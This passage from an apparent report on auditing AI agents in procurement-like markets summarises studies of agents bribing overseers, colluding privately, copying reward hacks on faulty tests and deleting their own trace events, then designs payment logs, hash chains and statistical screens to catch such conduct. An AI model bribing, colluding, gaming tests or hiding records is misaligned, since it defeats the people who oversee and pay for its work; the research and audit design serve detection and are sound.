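Luna members reacted to disclosure by offering more. Their offers roughly tripled or quadrupled in ordinary games and rose 9-fold to 16-fold in games with the scripted free rider. In those games, members under self-interested or mixed leaders cut their contributions by about half. This fits Muthukrishna's explanation, because members could see a free rider paying one point a round and often escaping a serious fine.

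Disclosure didn't seem to hurt Luna groups when there were no payments to disclose. Their earnings were 1% to 6% higher in disclosed games than in hidden ones, although Baltaji and Varshney don't report whether the differences are significant. Seeing other members' contributions and fines may have helped slightly, but seeing successful bribes did not.

In the paper, allowing payments cut Luna earnings by 8.4% to 20.2% in disclosed games and by 5.5% to 8.4% in hidden ones. Part of this gap arises because disclosed groups earned more before payments were allowed. Under self-interested leaders, allowing payments cut earnings in disclosed games by 20.2%, from 98.4 to 78.5. When payments are allowed in both cases, disclosure lowers earnings by 7.3%, from 84.7 in hidden games to 78.5 in disclosed ones.

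Earnings clearly improved only in groups with group-first Haiku leaders, where they rose by 9.1%, from 63.2 to 69.0. Contributions in these groups were very low, rising from 1.9 points out of 10 to only 2.8. Exposing bribes probably didn't cause the higher earnings, because there were almost no offers to expose and earnings rose by a similar amount in games without payments. When the scripted free rider was present, disclosure reduced these groups' earnings by 8.6%.

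### Other explanations for the losses

Bribery can't explain all the damage in the hidden Luna games, because offers were too rare. Members under self-interested leaders offered an average of about 0.05 points a round. That figure comes from games with the scripted free rider and excludes its offers, but Baltaji and Varshney report that members offered about as much in games without the free rider. Offers had to be whole points, so at most one decision in 20 included an offer. Even if every member who made an offer had contributed nothing that round instead of the usual 7.5 points, average contributions would have fallen by less than 0.4 points, but they fell by 1.2.

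Something else must have reduced contributions. The rules that allowed payments to the leader also allowed payments between ordinary members, which gave everyone another use for their points. A version that allowed only one kind of payment would show which mattered more.

The difference in fines is also only a correlation, since members chose when to make offers. They may have made them when the leader would have been lenient anyway, or more often in games where the leader had a small budget for fines. The scripted player's offers are less open to this problem because it paid one point every round. In games that included it, self-interested Luna leaders still fined free riders 6.5 points when they made no offer and 1.2 when they offered one point. A better test would have the same scripted free rider make offers only in randomly chosen rounds.

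No version included a scripted free rider that offered nothing, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the bribe and how much from the refusal to contribute. Haiku leaders generally showed no leniency in return for offers, yet without disclosure, two of the three kinds of Haiku group still lost about 17% of their earnings. This suggests that a persistent free rider can do a lot of harm without buying leniency.

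The case against disclosure is similarly limited. Members could see that a leader was taking bribes, but unlike the voters in Seyedin and colleagues' elections, they couldn't replace or punish it. They could only change their own contributions and payments. The notes attached to offers stayed private, so members saw how much someone had paid but not what the payer had asked for.

Members also saw everything that was disclosed at once. The group might have done better if members had seen the fines but not the offers, or if only an outside reviewer had seen the offers. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that disclosure helped people when the leader was strong or the pool paid well. Baltaji and Varshney varied both conditions but reported earnings averaged across them, so it is unclear whether disclosure helped language models in the same circumstances.

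### Cheating that spreads once it is accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives stronger evidence that seeing misconduct can cause more of it, because the experiments controlled what each agent saw. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test. They could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or write code designed to pass the test, which their instructions prohibited. The experiments involved no payments, but many of them used GPT-5.6 Luna, as Baltaji and Varshney did.

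7% of the Luna agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which showed whether each had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

When Vaid added a label stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But seeing a cheat labelled as rejected could still lead agents to cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat.

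Vaid suggests that agents got both permission and a method from the record. The method may matter less for bribery, since offering a point takes no skill. But a record of payments would still show which overseers accept them, and even refused offers might give other agents the idea of trying bribery.

Warnings from honest agents sometimes reduced cheating. A chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. But once the record contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. An honest agent's note in the record made almost no difference. Members in the disclosed bribery game had no public channel for warnings, so adding one would be worth testing.

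The habit also depended on an agent's memory. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty shared record. If the first record had also been empty, 32% cheated on the second problem. If the first record had shown an accepted cheat, 70% cheated when the same conversation continued, but only 39% did when a fresh agent took over with just its predecessor's notes. This gives some support to Tirole's advice to rotate supervisors, at least if the replacement doesn't inherit the full conversation.

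Not every model copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, and it did a different task from the Haiku leaders, so we can't infer from this result how it would set fines.

### Authority structure and choice of model

Even if models differ this much, a firm may need to do more than choose an overseer that refuses bribes. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) argue that the structure of authority matters more than the model, except for models that behave corruptly under every structure. They simulated governments in which 21 to 28 agents acted as institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and courts. Another language model checked the transcripts for corruption.

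They used three systems, labelled communist, socialist and US federal, which are simplified scenarios, not real countries. The table shows the share of runs with at least one clear case of what they call core corruption, which includes bribery, fraud, theft and favouritism.

| Model | Centralised executive ("communist") | Elected parliament and mixed economy ("socialist") | Separated branches ("US federal") |
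|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Structure seems to matter, since four of the six models had their lowest rate in the parliamentary system. But the table doesn't show that it matters more than the model. Rates ranged from 0% to 100% within the parliamentary system, or from 0% to 80% excluding the model that was always corrupt, while no model's rate varied by more than 60 percentage points between systems. GPT-5 mini did worst under a centralised executive and Claude under separated branches, so the best structure may depend on which model is in charge.

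Each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 60% is 26% to 88%. The three systems also differ in their agents, roles and economies, so the experiment can't show which feature reduced corruption. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru removed the political labels in extra runs with GPT-5 mini and saw broadly similar failures, so the labels alone are less likely to have caused them.

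The language model that graded the transcripts agreed fairly well with human readers. When it reported corruption, the human consensus agreed 82% of the time, and the model found 74% of the cases that people identified. However, one of the study's sample cases describes fuel smugglers bribing transport officers, which could be something an agent mentioned rather than did.

The study provides little evidence about payments in particular, because a run could count as corrupt even if no agent transferred money. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru planned a comparison in which agents couldn't transfer money, but they haven't run it.

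## What a payment record must contain to be reviewed

A reviewer usually arrives after the agents have made their deals and has only the records to work from. To judge a payment in the tender, the reviewer needs to know who paid whom, for what, for whose benefit, under what authority and on what condition, and what the recipient then decided. No payment system that agents use today records all of this, so the firm needs an audit log, a record of offers, payments and decisions that someone else can check later.

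### From questions to fields

The log should begin with offers, because a promise can change a decision even if no money moves. Each entry should give the offer's payer, recipient, amount, expiry time and exact condition. Shortening A's pivotal-vote promise to "$11 for support" would omit the condition that lets A avoid paying. The log should also include any conditions on the payer's own conduct, because they can hide a threat, as in the game of Chicken. It should keep refused offers, which show what the payer was trying to buy, and expired ones, which may have changed a decision before they lapsed.

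x402's optional extension, *Signed Offers & Receipts*, covers some of this. It describes how a seller's server can sign each price quote and, after payment, a receipt. The signed quote gives the price, the payment details and an expiry time, by default five minutes later. The receipt gives the item, the buyer's wallet address, the blockchain and the time. To protect privacy, it normally omits the code that identifies the transfer on the ledger, so a reviewer may have to match the receipt to the transfer by wallet and time. Neither document names an owner or a later decision. The seller signs both, so they could document B's translation service but not A's proposal to a panel member.

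A reply has to identify the exact offer it answers. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) works through a case in which an airline's agent books stranded passengers into three competing hotels. If a hotel revises its offer after a compliance check, separate logs can show a successful check and a valid acceptance, but not that both concern the same terms. In the paper's design, each reply cites a fingerprint of the offer, a short code that changes if the text changes. If B refuses $250 and accepts $300, the fingerprint shows which offer B accepted.

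For each transfer, the log must record the amount, the time, both wallet addresses and the ledger's transaction ID. It must also list the offers that the transfer settles, because one transfer can cover many small purchases.

Wallet addresses don't show who benefits from a payment. An agent's owner might pay through a second agent that looks unrelated, so the log must identify the legal person behind every agent that pays or is paid. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) includes this in a set of checks called "Know Your Agent", similar to those banks run on customers. The checks cover who operates an agent, its capabilities and permissions, what led to a given action, and who can stop or remedy that action.

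Gong distinguishes what an agent is able to do from what it is allowed to do. A's wallet might be able to send $300 without permission from A's owner. The mandate shows whether the payment was allowed, provided the log keeps the version that was in force at the time. But a mandate covers only the payer, so the log also needs to show what B's owner lets B sell and what the firm lets a panel member or overseer accept.

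An approval should cover the particular action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the only evidence of approval is a click in the agent's own chat window. The server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the email contradicts the firm's claim. Similarly, "A's owner approved payments" is much weaker evidence than "A's owner approved $300 to B for these two files."

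For a purchase, the log must state what the seller promised to deliver and include evidence that it arrived. Fingerprints of the translated files let a reviewer confirm that the firm received what B delivered, although someone still has to read the files to judge their quality. The log also needs a separate field for benefits in kind, with a rough value for each, because computing time and files of past bids don't appear on a payment ledger.

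The log must also connect each offer, transfer or gift to the recipient's decisions that affect the payer, such as votes, bids and fines. Software should make these links by matching agents and owners across records, since a bribed panel member has no reason to mention the bribe when it votes. The links should cover decisions made before the payment as well as after it, because the payer might wait until the vote is over to pay.

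*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging the data needed to make such links: messages with their times and routing, bids, prices, allocations, and what agents read from or write to memory. An audit architecture submitted to the IETF, a body that develops internet standards, also treats records of isolated events as insufficient and calls for records that connect intent, delegation, authorisation and execution.

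### A sample record and four payments

Suppose A has won the tender and hires B for two of the languages. All messages between the participants pass through a gateway, a server the firm controls. The table shows a record of A's payment to B.

| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Agents A and B, with the legal names of their owners | The firm, when bidders register |
| Offers | Monday 10:00, $250 for French and German, refused; 10:05, $300 for the same work, open until noon | Message gateway |
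| Condition | Both files arrive by Thursday | Message gateway |
| Reply | 10:07, B accepts the second offer and cites its fingerprint | Message gateway |
| Payer's authority | Mandate version 3: up to two languages, at most $300 | A's owner |
| Consent on the recipient's side | B may take paid work; the tender allows subcontracting | B's owner and the firm |
| Delivery | Wednesday 16:00, two files with fingerprints | The firm's file store |
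| Settled transfer | Wednesday 16:01, $300 from A's wallet to B's | Blockchain |
| Benefits in kind | Use of A's glossary for this job | The firm's file store |
| Later decisions | B bids $940 against A in the next tender | Tender platform |

The next table applies the same fields to this subcontract and three other deals. In the second, A pays a rival a dollar to keep the rival's quote high. In the third, A makes the pivotal-vote promise to all three panel members. In the fourth, A gives the overseer some computing time without asking for anything.

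| | Subcontract | Payment to a rival | Promise to voters | Gift to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer and condition | $300 for two languages | $1 if B quotes $1,000 and A quotes $600 | $11 for a yes vote if exactly two members vote yes | None |
| Deliverable | Two files | None | None | None |
| Settled transfer | $300 | $1 | None | None |
| Benefit in kind | Glossary | None | None | $5 of computing time |
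| Firm's consent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Recipient's decision | B bids against A again | B quotes $1,000 | All three vote for A | It reports no mistakes by A |
| Payment ledger alone | $300 from A to B | $1 from A to B | Nothing | Nothing |

A ledger of settled transfers omits the last two deals. It shows the first two, but the honest $300 payment looks more suspicious than the $1 payment, which resembles an ordinary small purchase.

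The condition exposes the dollar payment because it ties the payment to B's quote, but the condition might never pass through the gateway. If B's agent is a learning algorithm, A doesn't need to send it an offer, and the payment rule may exist only in software that A's owner controls. The reviewer would then have a transfer with no deliverable and a high quote from B, but no record of the $2,000 penalty that protects the deal.

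With the panel, everything depends on recording the offers, since neither the 3–0 vote nor the empty ledger gives the deal away.

The gift is recorded only in the field for benefits in kind. The gift's timing and the overseer's clean report give a reviewer reason to reread A's translation, but they don't prove a bribe, because the translation may have had no mistakes. If A had sent $5 instead, the ledger would show the transfer, but the reviewer would still need the register of owners to learn that the recipient was an overseer.

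### What existing proposals would record

Gong proposes an "evidence envelope" that would combine nine items: the mandate, budget, counterparty, policy version, quote, payment, delivery receipt, reconciliation record and the outcome of any referral to a person. In Gong's example, a risk-monitoring agent buys a price feed from an approved supplier and attaches the receipt to its risk report. The envelope would also document A's subcontract well. But it covers a single purchase from the buyer's side, so it doesn't include refused offers or the recipient's later decisions about the buyer. Gong notes that no common standard for this evidence has emerged, and the proposal is untested.

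Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five properties that a record needs before anyone can reach a defensible verdict.

| Property | What the record must allow | A possible failure in the tender |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Reconstructing each relevant action | It shows that A paid, but not whom |
| Lifecycle coverage | Following attempts, approvals and handovers | It omits the offer that B refused |
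| Policy checkability | Deciding whether an action broke a stated rule | It doesn't say who sat on the panel |
| Responsibility attribution | Tracing an action to the agents and people behind it | The trail stops at A's wallet |
| Evidence integrity | Detecting later changes | An administrator can edit entries unnoticed |

A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, if bidders may not pay panel members but no entry identifies who controls the receiving wallets, a reviewer can't tell from the log whether anyone broke the rule. This applies to rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. Even with complete records, a rule against payments "intended to influence" a vote would need someone to judge the payer's aim.

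Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of measurements. A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. The findings are only a proxy for poor records, because the scan looked for security weaknesses, such as tools that accept unchecked input from a model.

The second set covers Aegis, a program that checks agents' actions before they run and keeps signed records. It blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, negligible next to the seconds a language model can take to respond. Aegis identified the agent that acted but captured only part of the chain of delegation behind it, so the owners' identities in the sample record would be harder to obtain than the payment details.

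The third set tests what reviewers can recover when logs are missing. The method hides statistical signals in each agent's writing. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed all agent identifiers, the figure was only about 22% to 24%. This method might help identify who wrote a surviving bribe offer, but it can't recover an unrecorded transfer.

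The researchers built all three tools themselves and have not yet tested a complete audit of a single system. They suggest that developers publish an "Auditability Card" that answers a question about each property and explains what happens when logs are missing.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) has a more detailed format for individual actions, which records eight things: the proposed action, the rules that checked it, any human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the software versions, and who delegated the task. For A's $50 payment to a panel member, the record would show what A proposed, who approved it and whether the money arrived.

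The payment record deliberately excludes the model's private reasoning, which varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and may be something the model provider forbids customers to log. A reviewer would have to infer the paying agent's aim from its instructions, its offers and the surrounding decisions.

Structured fields also make records easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the proper field returned only that one. The researchers designed both the incident and the queries, so the advantage may be smaller in real investigations.

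*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format with required fields for an agent's identity, action type, outcome and trust level. Standard fields would help a reviewer combine logs from A's owner and B's owner, but someone still has to join those logs across organisations. In the tender, that would be the firm, because it runs the platform.

### Making entries hard to alter

Someone with access to the log might edit or delete evidence of a bribe. A hash chain makes this easier to detect. A hash function turns an entry into a fingerprint of fixed length, and each fingerprint in the chain also covers the one before it:

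$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, and the two bars mean that the function $H$ takes them joined together.

In a toy version, the calculation starts with 7. Each entry's fingerprint is found by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the payment in dollars and keeping the last three digits. For a first payment of $300, the fingerprint is 7 × 31 + 300 = 517.

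| Entry | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after changing $50 to $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A pays B | $300 | 517 | 517 |
| 2. A pays a panel member | $50 | 077 | 032 |
| 3. A pays for a document check | $20 | 407 | 012 |

If someone changes only the second amount, the calculation gives 032, but the log still contains 077. A person who controls the whole log could replace the last two fingerprints with 032 and 012, and the chain would pass the check again.

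The firm can prevent that with outside anchoring, which means depositing the latest fingerprint, 407, with an auditor or on a public blockchain before anyone changes the log. A rewritten chain then ends in a different number from the one deposited. The deposit also reveals a missing last entry, which the chain alone can't reveal because the first two entries still fit together.

The toy function is easy to defeat, since changing $50 to $1,050 would leave the fingerprint at 077. Real systems often use SHA-256, which cryptographers designed to make such matches infeasible to find.

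Bindschaedler and colleagues take the fingerprints of 100 events at a time and combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets a reviewer check one event without receiving the whole group. The researchers then combine the group's final fingerprint with the previous group's and post only the resulting fingerprint to a blockchain.

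Each layer was tested on a log of 10,000 simulated events, with tampering at ten positions. By itself, the hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten but missed those to the final event. Adding the Merkle tree caught those too. Only outside anchoring detected forks, in which the log's keeper maintains two internally consistent histories and shows each to different people.

Even with anchoring, someone who takes over the recorder can rewrite events that it has not yet posted. If it posts events in groups of 100 and records one event per second, up to 100 seconds of history could be unprotected.

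### Why an intact log can be false or incomplete

If nobody logs A's payment to the panel member, the toy chain has two entries, with fingerprints 517 and 047, and still passes every check, including a comparison with an outside deposit of 047. A false description also passes, because "$50 for a document check" gets just as valid a fingerprint as "$50 for a vote". Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

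Zhao proves that this limit applies whenever the party under review controls what enters the log. The proof compares two possible histories. For the tender, these would be one in which every bidder behaved honestly and one in which A offered a bribe that the log omits. If the log is identical in both, no rule based only on the log can establish that nobody offered a bribe. Signatures, hash chains and outside anchors don't help, because they protect only the entries that someone submitted.

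Disproving a claim of honesty is easier than proving one, because one authenticated offer can be enough if the reviewer also has a complete record of what the firm allowed. When the evidence fits both an honest and a dishonest history, Zhao recommends that the reviewer return a verdict of "undecidable" and name the missing record.

The remedy is a second record that the agent and its operators can't control, so several parties write the fields in the sample record. Agent A might leave an offer out of its own log, but the gateway would still have the message, and the tender platform would have the vote.

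Agent software rarely works this way. In all sixteen frameworks that *Hearsay* (2026) examined, only the software running the agent wrote the record. Readers could often name what went wrong in a run, but the best noticed only half of the alterations the researchers made to the records. Zhao reports that a hash chain caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications in the same project, while an outside log caught all of them.

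Serial numbers can reveal some missing records. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design in which independent monitors number the events on each channel, such as messages or tool calls. If the gateway's log jumps from message 41 to message 43, the reviewer knows that message 42 is missing. But a bribe that an agent arranges on an unmonitored channel leaves no gap in the numbering.

Records can also disappear without dishonesty. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that approves or refuses agents' actions and saves each decision before answering. Shaw caused 13 kinds of failure, including crashes and full disks, over 70 runs. Across 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision that reached an agent. In a comparison setup that didn't wait for the database to save each decision securely, crashes lost seven decisions across five runs, but every hash chain still passed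 its check.

A recorded approval doesn't prove that the payment happened. In the main tests, the service recorded 287 decisions without answering the agent and delivered another 4,548 too late. The sample record therefore also includes the transfer itself.

A reviewer can sometimes estimate how many events are missing by comparing logs. Suppose the gateway recorded 40 offers and the agents' own logs recorded 30, with 24 appearing in both. The agents' logs contain 24 of the gateway's 40 offers, or 60%. If they also contain 60% of all offers, there were 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. The two sources together contain 46 different offers, so about four are missing from both.

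This calculation assumes that a miss in one log doesn't make a miss in the other more likely. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the approach to components that lose records on their own. With only two system logs, the estimated range covered the true number in 10 of 277 runs, and the method needed a record of the end state to count the missing actions. According to the paper, agents have also deleted their own trace events when asked, and sometimes unprompted when this increased their reward. An agent that hides an offer from both logs breaks the assumption, so a low estimate shouldn't reassure the firm much.

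### Storage, business secrets and personal data

Recording short entries takes little time or storage. The full *Agent Flight Recorder* system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. At that size, 100,000 events would take up about 51 megabytes, although long messages and translated files would need more space. At the fees the researchers assumed, anchoring those events in groups of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network.

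Waiting for each record before acting can limit speed. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log handled a median of 58.5 decisions per second, or about 210,000 an hour. That is plenty for a translation tender, but an advertising market that runs a million auctions an hour would need faster equipment or several logs.

Business secrets are harder to deal with. Eberhardt and Habiba set out to study a record that all parties could share, but the hotels couldn't see one another's terms. Each hotel saw only its own dealings with the airline, and only the airline could compare all three. In the tender, only the firm could compare all the bids. Even then, a negotiating agent can reveal C's bid to B without stating it, because its counter-offer to B may depend on that bid.

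Giving every bidder the full log could also help bidders police a price-fixing pact, or it could encourage more bribes, as in Baltaji and Varshney's game. Letting only an authorised reviewer see the log avoids both problems, but the firm must protect the log from theft because it holds every bidder's prices and instructions in one place.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event under its own key, so the firm could open three entries out of a thousand for an auditor and keep the rest sealed. But the software derives those keys from a group key, so anyone who obtained it, perhaps through a court order, could read every entry in the group. Publishing only fingerprints can also reveal what an entry contains. If C knew everything except the price, it could try every price up to $1,000 until the fingerprint matched, unless the recorder had mixed in a secret random number.

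The log may also contain personal data. If B's owner is a freelance translator, the log reveals their name, income and working hours. Data-protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR limit data collection and can require deletion, but deleting an entry from a hash chain looks like tampering.

An operator can keep personal details in encrypted files outside the chain and destroy the key when someone has a right to erasure. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the operator must destroy or replace the group key as well as destroying the entry's key, because the group key could be used to recreate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether this satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps the data, and whether the remaining details still point to a person. Nian and colleagues leave open which privacy measures would preserve enough detail for an audit.

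## Finding purchased influence in the records

Suppose the log shows that A paid a panel member $50 for a "document check" on Monday and that the member voted for A on Tuesday. The vote is weak evidence that the payment was a bribe, because the member might have voted for A anyway. If A would win that member's vote in 80% of tenders without a bribe, and a bribed member always votes for A, the vote is only 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as likely with a bribe as without one. A reviewer who put the chance of a bribe at 10% before the vote should raise it to only about 12%.

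A may also buy services mainly from agents that already favour it for other reasons. To show that a payment changed a decision, a reviewer has to estimate what the recipient would have decided without it. A reviewer can rarely estimate this from a single decision, but might be able to from many.

### Same conduct, different treatment

To check whether payments influenced an overseer, the reviewer can compare the fines it gave to agents that paid it with the fines it gave to agents that behaved the same way but didn't pay. This requires a record of each agent's conduct, payments and fines. The table shows invented results for 100 translation jobs.

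| | Supplier paid the overseer | Supplier did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mistakes | 10 jobs, average fine $15 | 40 jobs, average fine $20 |
| 10 mistakes | 40 jobs, average fine $60 | 10 jobs, average fine $100 |
| All jobs | $51 | $36 |

Overall, suppliers that paid received higher fines, so the overseer looks honest. But they also made more mistakes. Among suppliers with the same number of mistakes, those that paid got off more lightly. The average gap is

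$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\bar f_0(c_i) - f_i\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of jobs with a payment, $f_i$ is the fine for job $i$, and $\bar f_0(c_i)$ is the average fine for unpaid jobs with the same conduct $c_i$. Here it is (10 × $5 + 40 × $40) ÷ 50 = $33. The lower fines that Baltaji and Varshney found for free riders who made offers come from a similar comparison.

Someone other than the overseer has to count the mistakes by rechecking at least a sample of the translations, since a bribed overseer may report none. The gap doesn't show whether the overseer went easy on suppliers that paid or punished the others for not paying. Suppliers that pay may also differ from the others in some way the log doesn't record, such as how quickly they correct their mistakes.

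### Assigning reviewers by lot

The firm can remove some of these doubts by having software choose the overseer for each job at random. Suppose A has paid overseer 1 but not overseer 2. If A could choose its overseer, it might send its best work to one of them. With random assignment, the two receive similar work from A on average, so a large difference in fines is unlikely to come from differences in the work.

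Overseer 1 might still be lenient with everyone, so the reviewer also needs the fines of suppliers that paid neither overseer. Suppose A's fines average $20 under overseer 1 and $70 under overseer 2, while the other suppliers' fines average $60 and $65. The gap is $50 for A and $5 for the others, so general leniency doesn't explain $45 of A's gap. The reviewer can then repeat the lottery thousands of times on a computer, keeping the fines fixed, to see how often chance alone produces a difference of $45 or more.

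This is much better evidence than the payment and the low fine alone, but the lottery assigns only jobs, so A and overseer 1 might still have a history that explains both the payment and the leniency. In a test environment, the firm could also randomize which jobs come with an offer. Any systematic difference in fines would then be an effect of the offers.

Randomly reassigning a corrupt overseer gives the firm better data about the problem but may also spread it. In the code-checking game that Cahyono studied, agents that had learned to break the rules often kept breaking them with a new partner.

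### How far a group falls below its best result

Sometimes the reviewer suspects a group but can't point to one decision. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure how much a suspected group costs everyone else. Their agents work as a team on tasks with a known joint score, such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling meetings, or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. The main measure is regret, the difference between the best joint score and the score the team achieved:

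$$\Delta = F(x^*) - F(\tilde x).$$

Here $x^*$ is the best set of actions and $\tilde x$ is what the agents did. If the best set is unknown, the result the agents reach without collusion can take its place.

A second measure shows who benefited. An agent's regret is the most it could have gained by changing only its own action. The suspected partners' advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the partners' average. If each partner could have gained $2 and each of the others $7, the advantage is $5. A language model also reads the messages and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5. On 36 transcripts, it agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with one another.

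In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs of the same problems without it. The partners' advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested. Any increase counted, however small, so chance alone would produce a rise in about nine or ten.

Averaged across the models, the private channel raised the collusion score for messages by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), so it reliably led to more suspicious talk. The partners' advantage also rose, by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on whether actions favoured the partners.

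Agents also failed to carry out explicit plans to collude, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In one test, they told two Kimi K2 agents to collude and let them choose tasks first, to check whether other agents had been taking the good ones. The partners still gained little because they passed over better tasks that were available. A reviewer who read only the messages would overestimate the damage in such cases, although the plan itself may break the firm's rules.

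Relying on total regret can also lead to the opposite mistake of missing a group that takes a larger share without shrinking the total. In the hospital task, when pairs that included the agent controlling shared supplies were told to favour themselves without harming the overall result, they usually gained an advantage while the team's regret stayed at its normal level.

In the tender, regret could expose a payment that looks trivial. A's $1 deal with B in the second-price auction has a regret of $200 for the firm. But to calculate this, the firm would have to know the competitive price, and it can't rerun the tender without payments unless the suppliers' owners cooperate. The method also requires the reviewer to know which agents to suspect, and a low score may just mean that the agents did the task badly.

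### Screens for rigged bids

Procurement researchers often have no access to messages or payments, so they look for traces of a bidding ring in the bids. *Recurrent losers* (2026) lists four strategies that the OECD distinguishes: submitting bids meant to lose, declining to bid, taking turns winning, and dividing up customers or territories. Each leaves different traces, but many tests need the losing bids, which public records often omit.

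A screen is a statistic that describes how the bids in a tender are spread out. A common one is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For quotes of $700, $800 and $900, it is $100 ÷ $800, or 12.5%. For quotes of $980, $990 and $1,000, it is about 1%. Rigged bids tend to be closer together because the losing bidders no longer base their bids on their own costs. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of railway contracts, also measures the spread of the losing bids alone.

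Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, combined such screens with information about who bid against whom. Their model links tenders that have similar bidders and took place at about the same time, so evidence from one tender affects the assessment of the others. They trained it on all but one market and tested it on the remaining one.

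| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Eight Swiss and Japanese markets | 91.4% average accuracy |
| Eleven markets, adding Brazil, Finland and Sweden | 84.4% average accuracy |
| Finland, competitive tenders | 98 of 310 wrongly flagged |
| Finland, rigged tenders | 29 of 161 missed |

The 91.4% accuracy is probably optimistic. It is the best average among 34 combinations of training settings, the worst of which reached 79.0%. Imhof and colleagues seem to have compared the settings on the same markets they used to report accuracy. The model also did badly on school milk contracts in Ohio, where rigging had little effect on the spread of bids.

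Linking similar tenders led the model to wrongly flag 18 of the 38 competitive tenders in a Swiss market where the same few firms bid before and after a cartel ended. The rigged tenders may have affected the competitive ones' scores. A firm that keeps inviting A, B and C could get false flags for the same reason.

Screens are weakest against the side payment that matters most here, paying a rival to stay out. In some of the Swedish cases, firms received compensation for not entering a market. A missing bid leaves no number to analyse, and Imhof and colleagues consider a ring that relies only on such payments difficult or impossible to detect from the spread of bids. Their screens also need at least three bids, so if A paid B to withdraw from a three-way tender, the reviewer couldn't calculate them.

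Under some auction rules, rigging can spread bids further apart. Suppose A, B and C quote their true costs of $600, $800 and $880 in a second-price tender. The coefficient of variation of the bids is 19%. If A pays both rivals to quote $1,000, it rises to 27%, and a screen that looks for bids close together would rate the rigged tender as more competitive.

A bid-rigging ring can also be harder to detect when honest firms bid in the same tender. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) therefore calculates screens for subgroups of the bids in a tender. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) calculates them for groups of firms instead of whole tenders, using data from Italy, Japan and Switzerland.

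Bidders who collude carefully can make their contract awards look competitive. In *Swimming in Dark Water*, Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026) studied road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino who rigged nearly every contract from 1999 to early 2005. The firms met weekly and did not pay one another. They generally gave each contract to a nearby firm with spare capacity, which was likely to have the lowest costs. A firm that cheated risked losing its supply of asphalt. The collusion raised prices by at least 45%.

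Two standard tests often missed this cartel. One checks whether a firm's bid helps to predict another's after allowing for their costs, and it cleared 83% of the 103 pairs of firms. The other checks whether firms respond to costs in the same way, and it cleared 67%. Both tests cleared 42% of the pairs. After the cartel collapsed, the second test flagged 14 of 26 pairs, a higher rate than while the firms were colluding, although the sample is small. Imhof, Madies and Huber recommend combining methods and think simple screens based on the spread of bids would probably have caught the cartel.

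### Votes that break a pattern

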